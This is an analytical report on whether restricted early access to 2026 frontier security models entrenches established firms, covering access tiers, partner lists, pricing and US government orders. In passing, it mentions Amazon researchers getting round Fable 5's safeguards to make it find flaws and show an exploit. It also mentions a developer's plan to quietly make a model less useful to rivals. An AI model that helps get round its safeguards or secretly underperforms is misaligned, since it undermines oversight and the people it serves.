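# Does tiered early access to frontier AI models entrench incumbent firms?

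## What tiered early access is, and what entrenchment would mean

Tiered early access means giving a new artificial intelligence model first to selected customers, while everyone else waits or receives a version that is weaker or has more safeguards. In 2026 it became a common way to launch the strongest models. On 7 April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and offered it only to members of its Project Glasswing programme. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, soon set up its own limited release. Both companies cited safety, saying that defenders should have such a model first because attackers could use it too.

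The worry about competition is that a firm with early access to a better tool can win customers while its rivals wait, and may keep them after the rivals catch up. The developer chooses which firms get early access. How much this access affects competition depends on what the developer holds back, from whom, and for how long.

### How a model reaches its customers

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. It runs in large data centres, and customers pay to use it remotely. Many businesses use an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model, and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Others use a finished product such as ChatGPT or a coding assistant. Large companies often buy access through a cloud reseller they already have a contract with. A model is generally available when any paying customer can use it on standard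 terms. Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists all its outlets: Anthropic's own API and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

The way a firm gets access to a model affects what it can do with it. A small security company with API access can build its own scanner on top of the model and sell it, which it cannot do with only a chat window. A firm that a developer turns away cannot get access through a reseller instead. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS (2026), told customers that the later Fable 5.1 carries extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever Anthropic offers it.

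Open-weight models work differently. Anyone can download their parameters and run them, so the maker has no way to choose its users after release.

### What a developer can hold back

The simplest way to tier access is by customer. In September 2026, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale but limited a related model, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

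The public and restricted versions of a model may be the same model with different safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. Fable 5 had classifiers, which are programs that screen requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry went to an older, less capable model instead. Approved Mythos customers did not have this screening.

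OpenAI also tiers access by use. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how the model at each level responds when asked to write a working attack for a published software flaw. The default model refuses. The version for verified defenders writes the attack but will not run it against a live system. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which only a small group of partners could use, writes the attack and runs it against a live system. OpenAI said it had trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable.

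Price can also determine who gets access first. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Notebookcheck reported that subscribers needed a plan costing at least $100 a month to use the model in the ordinary chat window, and that the $100 plan was capped at 50 messages a week and the $200 plan at 200. Buying extra credits did not bring earlier access.

Nationality is the bluntest criterion for access. Louise Marie Hurel gives an example in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company cut off every customer to comply.

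*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of a supplier that withholds its best product, offers two quantities for comparing such schemes. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the generally available one, as a share of the restricted model's capability. If the restricted model completes 80 of 100 test tasks and the general one 60, τ is (80 − 60) / 80, or 0.25. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers excluded. A developer with 10,000 business customers that admits 50 of them has a κ of 0.995. κ is close to 1 whenever a programme admits only a small share of customers, so such programmes differ mainly in τ.

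However, a single figure for τ can mislead because the gap varies by task. Between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it was zero for drafting a contract, since both models had the same capabilities for that task, but large for testing whether an attack works. A law firm outside Project Glasswing lost nothing by June, while a company that tests its clients' security by breaking into their networks may have lost a good deal.

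### Safety, scarcity and ordinary testing

Developers also hold models back for reasons unrelated to attackers. They may lack the chips to serve everyone, or want a few customers to find the faults first, as in ordinary beta testing. These motives have been mixed for years. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages and shared it with partners, saying that people needed time to assess each version.

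In *Cut Off*, the AI policy writer Leicht argues that three pressures now push in the same direction and strengthen one another. The first is security. Developers fear misuse and distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Leicht estimates that developers who use distillation to follow the leader are six to nine months behind the frontier, which leaves the leader little time to earn back its research costs. The obvious defence is to be more selective about who gets an API key.

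Computing power is also scarce. A software company can serve another thousand customers for almost nothing, but every additional user of a frontier model takes up chips that someone else wanted. Leicht thinks efficiency gains help less than people hope, because they make last year's model cheaper while the newest one keeps getting more expensive. The US government may also start by vetting models for security and later use its control as leverage in trade or diplomacy.

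The point about chips contradicts an older, influential analysis, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), which assumed that models are very expensive to train and very cheap to serve. If so, a developer wants as many customers as it can get, and turning some away gives up a lot of revenue, which needs explaining. If chips are scarce, turning customers away loses almost no revenue, because others will take their place. Weekly message caps on a $200 subscription suggest that Leicht's account is closer to conditions in 2026.

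Leicht's forecast has been partly right. Leicht predicted that start-ups might never get clean API access to new models, but Fable 5 reached the open API two months after Mythos Preview appeared. OpenAI also planned to extend GPT-6 Astra from a limited set of organisations to API developers within days, though only trusted testers kept access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The part of the forecast about government came true within weeks. By late June, OpenAI could offer its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the Trump administration had approved, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

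It is hard to tell from outside which motive is at work, because each would lead a developer to choose much the same companies. A developer worried about attacks picks big companies whose software is widely used, one short of chips picks the customers who pay most, and one that wants feedback picks companies with engineers to spare. Giving access to famous companies is also good advertising. *Release tension* (2026), an article in *The Economist*, reports that an Asian bank's board summoned its chief executive within days of the Mythos announcement to ask how the bank could get access. In its account of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, OpenAI mentions both misuse monitoring and partner feedback, so that programme was both a safety measure and a beta test.

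The terms of sale sometimes suggest why a developer restricts a model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same technical specifications and the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a shortage of chips cannot explain why Anthropic restricted one and sold the other to anybody. No such comparison was possible for Mythos Preview in April and May, because no version with safeguards was on general sale. Anthropic was also so short of computing power at the time that it was seeking capacity from its rival xAI.

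### Two kinds of incumbent

Tiered access could entrench two groups. Developer incumbents are the established firms that build and sell frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Customer incumbents are the established software, security and banking companies that get the models early.

Developers had advantages before tiered access began. Vipra and Korinek list high fixed costs, first-mover advantages and limited supplies of data, talent and computing power, and conclude that the market for the very best models tends towards natural monopoly. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, adds that large technology firms' control of distribution channels lets them shape who succeeds. Tiering adds discretion over who may build on the best model, and when.

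That discretion matters most under vertical integration, where a firm supplies an input to businesses it also competes with. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding tools, and so do many of their API customers. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites broken contracts at Elon Musk's other companies and a lack of trust. That may well be the whole reason, but SpaceX also builds frontier models, and an outsider has no good way to tell whether competition played a part.

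The interests of the two groups can conflict. A large software company benefits from getting a model before its competitors, but loses if the developer uses the same model to replace the company's product. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, expects such losses to be common and names Microsoft as a company that could suffer them.

### A head start that fades, persists or grows

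Two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, look for flaws in banks' software. Each quarter twenty banks pick a supplier, and normally each firm wins ten. Alder gets a restricted model on 1 January, and Birch gets an equally good one, from the same developer or another, on 1 April. During its three-month head start, Alder wins fourteen of the twenty banks.

Suppose the contracts run for a year. From April, Birch can do the same work as Alder, and the split returns to ten banks each. When Alder's extra banks come up for renewal, Birch can bid for them on equal terms, so Alder's extra business from the winter gives it no lasting advantage.

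If the same banks had five-year contracts and had to rebuild their reporting systems to change supplier, new business would still split evenly from April, but Alder would keep its four extra banks for years after its tool had stopped being better. This advantage would last but not grow, and Birch might still undo it by offering to pay the banks' switching costs.

Now suppose Alder's winter work leaves it with records of thousands of confirmed flaws, which it uses to improve its scanner. It wins fifteen banks as clients in spring and sixteen in summer, and each new client brings more records. The developer, happy with Alder's feedback, also gives it the next model on 1 April, the same day Birch receives the old one. Birch never catches up, even though each head start lasts only three months.

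Entrenchment is a competitive advantage that outlasts the head start that caused it and that rivals cannot erode with a better product, a lower price or harder selling. Alder's one-year contracts do not qualify, its five-year contracts are borderline, and its growing data with repeated selection does qualify. Some people in the industry think the last case is realistic. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has written that firms that are early to build systems that learn from their own work will gain an advantage that is hard to copy. Thompson quotes the passage, but it is a prediction, and Microsoft sells such systems.

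### Five questions to ask

Whether a particular programme entrenches anyone comes down to five questions.

1. Do the excluded firms need the restricted model? Most businesses probably do not. Anthropic's *Models overview* tells customers who are unsure to start with Opus 5.5, which is not even its most capable generally available model. Security firms are the likeliest exception, and even for them OpenAI thinks its middle level of access covers the vast majority of defensive work.

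2. Are there substitutes? *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that open-weight models remain close to the closed frontier and match it on several valuable tasks for much less money. It also finds that many users go on paying several times the price for closed models, which points to substantial switching costs. In cybersecurity, Hurel writes, the deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw was still confined to closed models in June.

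3. Does the supplier compete with the firms it excludes? If so, it has a motive for foreclosure, which means weakening rivals by denying or degrading something they need. A supplier with no competing product can still entrench the customers it selects, without meaning to.

4. How long is the head start? The clock stops when the excluded firm first uses an equal capability from any source, which may be well before the developer opens its own programme.

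5. Does the advantage outlast the head start? This decides the matter, and it is the hardest to observe, because selected firms were usually large and successful already. A bank that was winning customers before it got the model may go on winning them for the same old reasons.

### Where opinions divide

Those who think tiering builds moats, or lasting barriers against competitors, emphasize the supplier's freedom to choose. According to *The Inference Bottleneck*, the extra profits last as long as the provider withholds the model, and competition among ordinary models does not reduce them. The argument is strongest when only one company has such a model and weakens once a rival releases an equal one. The paper also concedes that these programmes tend to widen over time. Thompson focuses on motive, arguing that Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety reasons and that they keep turning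 out to be good for business. At the launch of Fable 5, the company planned to quietly make the model less useful to anyone developing rival frontier models, arguing that faster progress by less careful developers is dangerous. After criticism, it switched to openly routing such requests to an older model.

Others expect competition to keep prices down. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* counts five, six or seven developers near the top, too many for any of them to charge monopoly prices. But the article concludes that a developer with a narrow lead may be better off keeping its best model for its own products, because competition makes selling access less profitable. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has disavowed the idea.

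A third camp accepts some loss of competition for the sake of safety. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access to the most capable systems should depend on legitimate need, organisational responsibility and technical safeguards, with every use traceable to an accountable party. Vipra and Korinek, though concerned about monopoly, grant that having fewer competitors may reduce the pressure to rush models out. But a large bank already has the compliance staff and logging systems that a scheme like MAIAM requires, while a six-person start-up would have to find the money for them.

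Hurel is less concerned with the tiers themselves than with who sets them, what criteria are published, and what recourse is open to those left out. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes a related complaint about the US government's unpublished rules for reviewing new models, which the big companies had read but most open-source developers had not. This objection applies even if head starts are short. If the same few firms are chosen each time for undisclosed reasons, a rival cannot find out what it would have to do to join them.

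## Who got the restricted models of 2026, and for how long

Many partners had already used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), so counting from that date understates their head start. The evidence on all these programmes is also limited because most of it comes from the developers, who name their best-known customers but seldom the rest.

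### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three sell security products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), and three make devices or chips (Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia). The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and a nonprofit, the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software.

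Members were to use the model on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing their code, secure their devices and simulate attacks on their own systems. In April it said nothing about members building the model into products for sale. As far as the published terms show, a security vendor could at first use Mythos Preview to fix flaws in its own software but not to sell a better scanner.

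The company set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if the first fifty members had split the full amount equally. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also distributed the model to members through their clouds.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company would not name them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also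 got access.

Anthropic chose the newcomers by how much harm an attack on their code would do, and each also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A tiny nonprofit that maintains widely used code can qualify on potential harm, but a security start-up with fifty clients probably can't, however good its engineers are.

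A week later the public got Fable 5, and Mythos Preview users could upgrade to Mythos 5. This changed little for security firms without Mythos access. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said Fable 5's filters would divert some legitimate security work as well as attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The government's order of 12 June then temporarily cut off everyone's access to both models.

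Outsiders first got some use of Mythos on 21 August, when Anthropic let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through its Claude Security product. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the danger lies in direct access, because someone who can type anything into a model can try to steer it towards an attack. Receiving only a list of flaws and suggested patches leaves much less room to do so.

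The biggest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the program had only loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's lesser models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, all of which include the newest Mythos models.

Defense Access is for people who analyse malicious software, respond to break-ins and confirm flaws. Individuals can apply with a passport or other photo ID, even on a consumer plan, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. Red Team Access is for teams that stage attacks, with up to 75 users per organisation. Anthropic aims to answer those applications in two weeks, but heavy demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access, with up to 25 users, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank payment systems. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with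 the US government.

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. New applicants for that level have to show that they are allowed to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Roughly 200 organisations that Anthropic picked in April and June therefore kept top-level access when the rules changed, and repeated selection of this kind could turn short head starts into a lasting lead. This access may have little commercial value, since few firms' main business is testing attacks on power grids.

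Mythos 5.2, released in November, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is about a third of Mythos Preview's price. Suppliers with captive customers don't usually cut prices so fast, though cheaper computing may explain part of the fall.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started an invitation-only pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A week after the Glasswing announcement, it added GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a more permissive model for security work, and said it would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The first users were nonetheless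 a vetted group of security vendors, organisations and researchers.

GPT‑5.5‑Cyber followed on 7 May for defenders of critical infrastructure. On 22 June, OpenAI released the full version alongside OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) and began letting approved security vendors put GPT‑5.5, with loosened safeguards, into products for their customers. Until then, approved organisations had mostly used the models for themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general model, followed on 26 June. OpenAI at first restricted it at the US government's request, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*.

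On 10 August OpenAI divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends that most defenders use Daybreak Blue, which loosens the safeguards on general models. Daybreak Red adds specialist models, beginning with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, for teams that develop and test attacks.

OpenAI measured how often each version complied with requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber complied 95.0% of the time and the earlier GPT‑5.5‑Cyber 57.3%. GPT‑5.6 Sol complied 2.0% of the time with Daybreak Blue and 1.5% without it. If these rates measured capability, the tier gap τ between Red and Blue would be (95.0 − 2.0) / 95.0, or 0.98.

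But the test counts refusals, which depend little on a model's skill. GPT‑5.6 Sol beat the specialist model on another OpenAI test, which scores models on finding flaws and writing them up. A firm that hunts for flaws lost little by having only Blue, but one that sells simulated attacks missed most of what was new.

GPT‑6 Cyber widened the gap in skill as well. A limited number of Daybreak Red customers were testing it by 24 September (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*), six weeks before OpenAI announced it on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It scored 48.5% on a test of exploiting known flaws, against 32.1% for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. These are OpenAI's figures, reported third-hand in a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. They imply a τ of 0.34 even within Daybreak Red, because each member organisation needs separate approval from OpenAI to use the new model. The directory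 lists the price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens.

OpenAI's lower tier, Blue, has been falling behind. Its members get looser safeguards on GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol and the first GPT‑6 Sol and Luna models, according to OpenAI's help pages. On GPT‑6 Astra and the listed 6.1 and 6.2 models, they get the same refusals as the public. OpenAI says it is working on giving them the looser settings for Astra. Anthropic's lowest tier already includes Mythos 5.2.

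### How long everyone else waited

The table covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, and all dates are in 2026. "Guarded" means a version with the standard public safeguards. Google was a launch partner and distributor in Glasswing, but it is unknown whether it restricts any of its Gemini models in the same way.

| Restricted model | First selected access | General availability of an equal or guarded version | Days between | Customers admitted | Published criteria |
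|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April; some partners weeks earlier | Fable 5 (guarded), 9 June | 63 | About 50, then about 200 from 2 June; technology firms first, later utilities, healthcare and software vendors | Critical software; from June, catastrophic harm if attacked |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Fable 5 (guarded), 9 June | 0 | Mythos Preview users; total unknown | As for Mythos Preview |
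| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Fable 5.1 (guarded), same day | 0 | Number unknown; vetted organisations, and verified individuals from 6 October | Detailed, by tier, from 6 October |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Fable 5.2 (guarded), November | 0 | Number unknown; verified defenders and life scientists | Detailed, by tier |
| GPT‑5.4‑Cyber | 14 April | Unknown | Unknown | Number unknown; vetted vendors, organisations and researchers | Identity checks; otherwise unknown |
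| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | 7 May | GPT‑5.5 (guarded), about 23 April | None; the general model came first | Number unknown; defenders of critical infrastructure | Type of work, verification and account security |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 26 June | Same model (guarded), by 10 August; exact date unknown | At most 45 | Small group; number unknown | Unknown |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | 10 August; some customers earlier | GPT‑5.6 Sol (guarded), by 10 August | None from the announcement | Number unknown; Daybreak Red members | General factors only |
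| GPT‑6 Astra | 3 September | Same model (guarded); date unknown | Unknown | Number unknown; business users in Daybreak | General factors only |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | By 24 September, in testing | None known | Still restricted | Number unknown; some Daybreak Red members | Separate approval; criteria unknown |

The 63-day figure for Mythos Preview understates the wait a little, because the government's order took Fable 5 off sale three days after its launch. From June on, Anthropic released each restricted model alongside a version with some functions blocked, so customers who did not need those functions did not have to wait.

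Two other dates matter more to a security firm. Outsiders could first get a Mythos scan through Claude Security 136 days after the Glasswing announcement, and verified defenders could first apply to use a Mythos model directly 182 days after it.

Those figures apply only if the firm couldn't get a comparable model elsewhere. GPT‑5.5 went on sale about 16 days after the Glasswing announcement, and recent testing had found it nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). GPT‑5.5‑Cyber followed 30 days after the announcement, and a person familiar with it told Axios that it was roughly on par with Mythos. The wait therefore depended more on vetting than on technology. A security firm that OpenAI approved may have been only a few weeks behind the Glasswing partners, while one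 that neither developer admitted could have waited half a year for an equal tool.

### Who the customers were

Anthropic and OpenAI named 30 different organisations in three lists: Anthropic's launch partners, the seven companies OpenAI mentioned when it released GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, and the sixteen Daybreak partners in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The last column shows how many of them sell security products or services, and so compete with firms that had to wait.

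| Type | Organisations | Sell security |
|---|---|---|
| Security and network protection | Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Gen Digital, Palo Alto Networks, Semgrep, SentinelOne, Snyk, Socket, Sophos | 12 of 12 |
| Consulting, accounting and testing | Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, EY, IBM, KPMG, NCC Group, PwC, SpecterOps | 9 of 9 |
| Cloud, software and devices | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft | 3 of 4 |
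| Chips | Broadcom, Intel, Nvidia | 1 of 3 |
| Banking | JPMorganChase | 0 of 1 |
| Nonprofit | Linux Foundation | 0 of 1 |

Twenty-five of the 30 sell security in some form. Twenty-three have their headquarters in the United States and the other seven in Europe. Nearly all are large. The clearest exceptions, all from OpenAI's lists, are Semgrep and Socket, start-ups that check software for weaknesses, and SpecterOps, which specialises in simulated attacks.

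The names in the table are a biased sample, because developers like to announce famous partners and security vendors are the obvious ones to name in a press release about security. Nearly 190 of Glasswing's about 200 members are not in the table. Many of them, according to Anthropic, run power stations, water systems or healthcare services, and a water company with a better scanner doesn't take business from anyone.

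It is also hard to say who was excluded, because Anthropic didn't name about 40 of the organizations it gave access. Fortinet and SentinelOne, which compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were not Glasswing launch partners, but either could have been among those 40. Both later appeared on OpenAI's lists, SentinelOne just a month after Glasswing began. Because OpenAI had a similar model, rivals of the first group had another way to get access.

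Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are in both programmes. The largest vendors were the first to gain the advantage of having two suppliers. When Mythos 5 became unavailable overnight in June, Cisco could keep working because it already had OpenAI's models, and the other two could too if they had them by then. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration the suspension caused.

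In June OpenAI also began letting selected vendors sell products and services built on its models, and in August Anthropic said it was working with its partners to do the same. From then on, early access could directly win vendors customers as well as make their own code safer.

### The developers' own security products

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the security firms they supply. By early June, Anthropic had released Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches. It ran on public models at first, then on Mythos 5 and now on Mythos 5.2. OpenAI sells Codex Security, which finds flaws, tests possible attacks in an isolated environment and proposes fixes. OpenAI was also preparing a product to help customers run GPT‑6 Cyber, Forlini reported, and had put Dali Rajic, its new chief revenue officer, in charge of selling security to businesses.

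Both developers could therefore gain by keeping a better model from a rival scanner, but only if the rival's customers come to them. If a small vendor loses its clients to Palo Alto Networks, Anthropic earns no more from Claude Security and may lose the token sales it would have made to the small vendor.

Anthropic's conduct in August is the best evidence that a developer's own product gets an advantage. Claude Security customers could scan with Mythos 5 from August 21. Anthropic told other vendors that the model was "coming soon" to partners' tools, and those that were not yet partners could register their interest. The safety argument for Claude Security, that users see only the results, applies just as well to another company's scanner. However, Anthropic does need time to check that the other scanner really hides the model.

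Anthropic's current terms are still stricter for products sold to others than for internal use. A verified security firm may use Claude on its own systems, but it needs a second approval for each service or product it sells. Its staff can run the model and give clients the finished work, or it can sell a defensive product whose users never direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, so a start-up that sells a security chatbot cannot give its clients the loosened safeguards.

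Pricing may also put rivals at a disadvantage. Anthropic charges its ordinary token rates for Mythos scans, with no extra fee for Claude Security. A rival that buys the same tokens at the list price has to add its own margin, so it must offer something that Claude Security lacks. Large vendors have advantages such as years of data on attacks and software already installed on their clients' machines, but a small company that sells only a scanner has less to justify a higher price.

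OpenAI similarly bars ordinary Daybreak members from reselling access or building it into anything their customers use. Firms that want to do so have to join a separate partner programme, where the customer never gets the model itself. This has a plausible safety purpose, because OpenAI vets the partners but cannot vet all of their clients. It also means OpenAI decides which security companies may sell its strongest security models.

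Security vendors make up most of the names both companies chose to publicise, so this does not look like a plan to shut them out. The more likely danger is that the developers and the big vendors split the market, with the vendors selling the models to large clients and the developers selling scans directly to everyone else.

### Complaints, and routes for smaller defenders

Axios reported in June that organisations had spent April and May privately lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure were "scrambling for access". The article named none of them. A firm still waiting for approval has good reason not to criticise Anthropic publicly, so published complaints probably understate how unhappy those without access were.

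Named critics of the restrictions tend to speak after they have gained access. Mark Lambert, chief product officer of the security company ArmorCode, told IT Brief UK that attackers had "never waited for permission to use powerful AI", while defenders had worked with models that stopped short of what real attackers do. ArmorCode had by then joined Anthropic's verification programme. Cycode, another security vendor, announced that its own admission would let it do more for customers, which suggests that vendors see access as a selling point.

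Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders who already had access to frontier models met high refusal rates, because developers were trying not to help attackers. OpenAI responded with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which it said addressed researchers' complaints about the model's predecessor. However, only Daybreak Red members received the new model, and individuals cannot ordinarily apply for Red.

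On 3 September OpenAI gave GPT‑6 Astra to business users in Daybreak and promised paying ChatGPT users a version with added safeguards, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that customers who had to wait were frustrated, and that Altman apologised and promised wider access soon. Most of these customers were not security firms, and they are unlikely to have lost business because of a short wait for a general assistant.

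Smaller defenders have more ways to get access than they had in April. Open-source maintainers could apply to Anthropic from the start through Claude for Open Source, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million credit fund, although it planned to begin with a small number of larger grants. OpenAI gives selected maintainers credits and conditional access to Codex Security, and its *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. Credits lower costs, but an organisation that fails the vetting cannot spend them on a restricted model.

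Individuals can apply for access to restricted models. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, a blogger already enrolled in OpenAI's programme, described applying for Anthropic's as well. OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, but meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

Small companies that test their clients' defences now have written rules to meet, at least at Anthropic. A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with an industry accreditation or one recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. A six-person company could meet these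 requirements. The cap of 75 users may even help small firms, since it restricts a consultancy with a thousand testers but not a team of twenty. Firms also need the paperwork for working on clients' systems, background checks and company-controlled devices.

OpenAI uses vaguer criteria. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A vendor that protects thousands of companies can demonstrate that ability more easily than one that protects ten, though OpenAI says a purchase or contract alone cannot guarantee access. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and can use any lower tier they qualify for in the meantime.

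## Government approval of early customers

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. By mid-July they reportedly needed the US government to approve their partner lists, under rules that, as of November, officials were still refusing to publish.

### The June order

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability.

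A participating developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it, but it doesn't limit how long those partners, which the government helps choose, may have the model before everyone else. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as running up to public release instead, as PPC Land (2026) does. If a developer handed over a model on 1 September and officials took the full 30 days, partners could start on 1 October, while the public might wait until November or January.

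Trump also wrote that the order did not authorise any mandatory licence for new models. Like most executive orders, it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a firm left off a partner list cannot use the order to challenge that decision.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the government showed that it could take a model off the market without any framework. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a nonprofit's lawsuit to make the government release its rules. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched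 both models off for everyone.

The government acted on a report from Amazon, a Glasswing launch partner that also resells Anthropic's models. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if its tests were sound, the shutdown deprived defenders of a tool while barely hindering attackers.

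The legal reasoning may matter for longer than the shutdown did. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised businesses since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control remote access. If the new interpretation survives in court, Commerce can decide without a new law which foreigners may use any similar American model online.

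On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some customers to use Mythos 5 again. An annex to his letter listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

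### GPT-5.6 Sol and the releases after it

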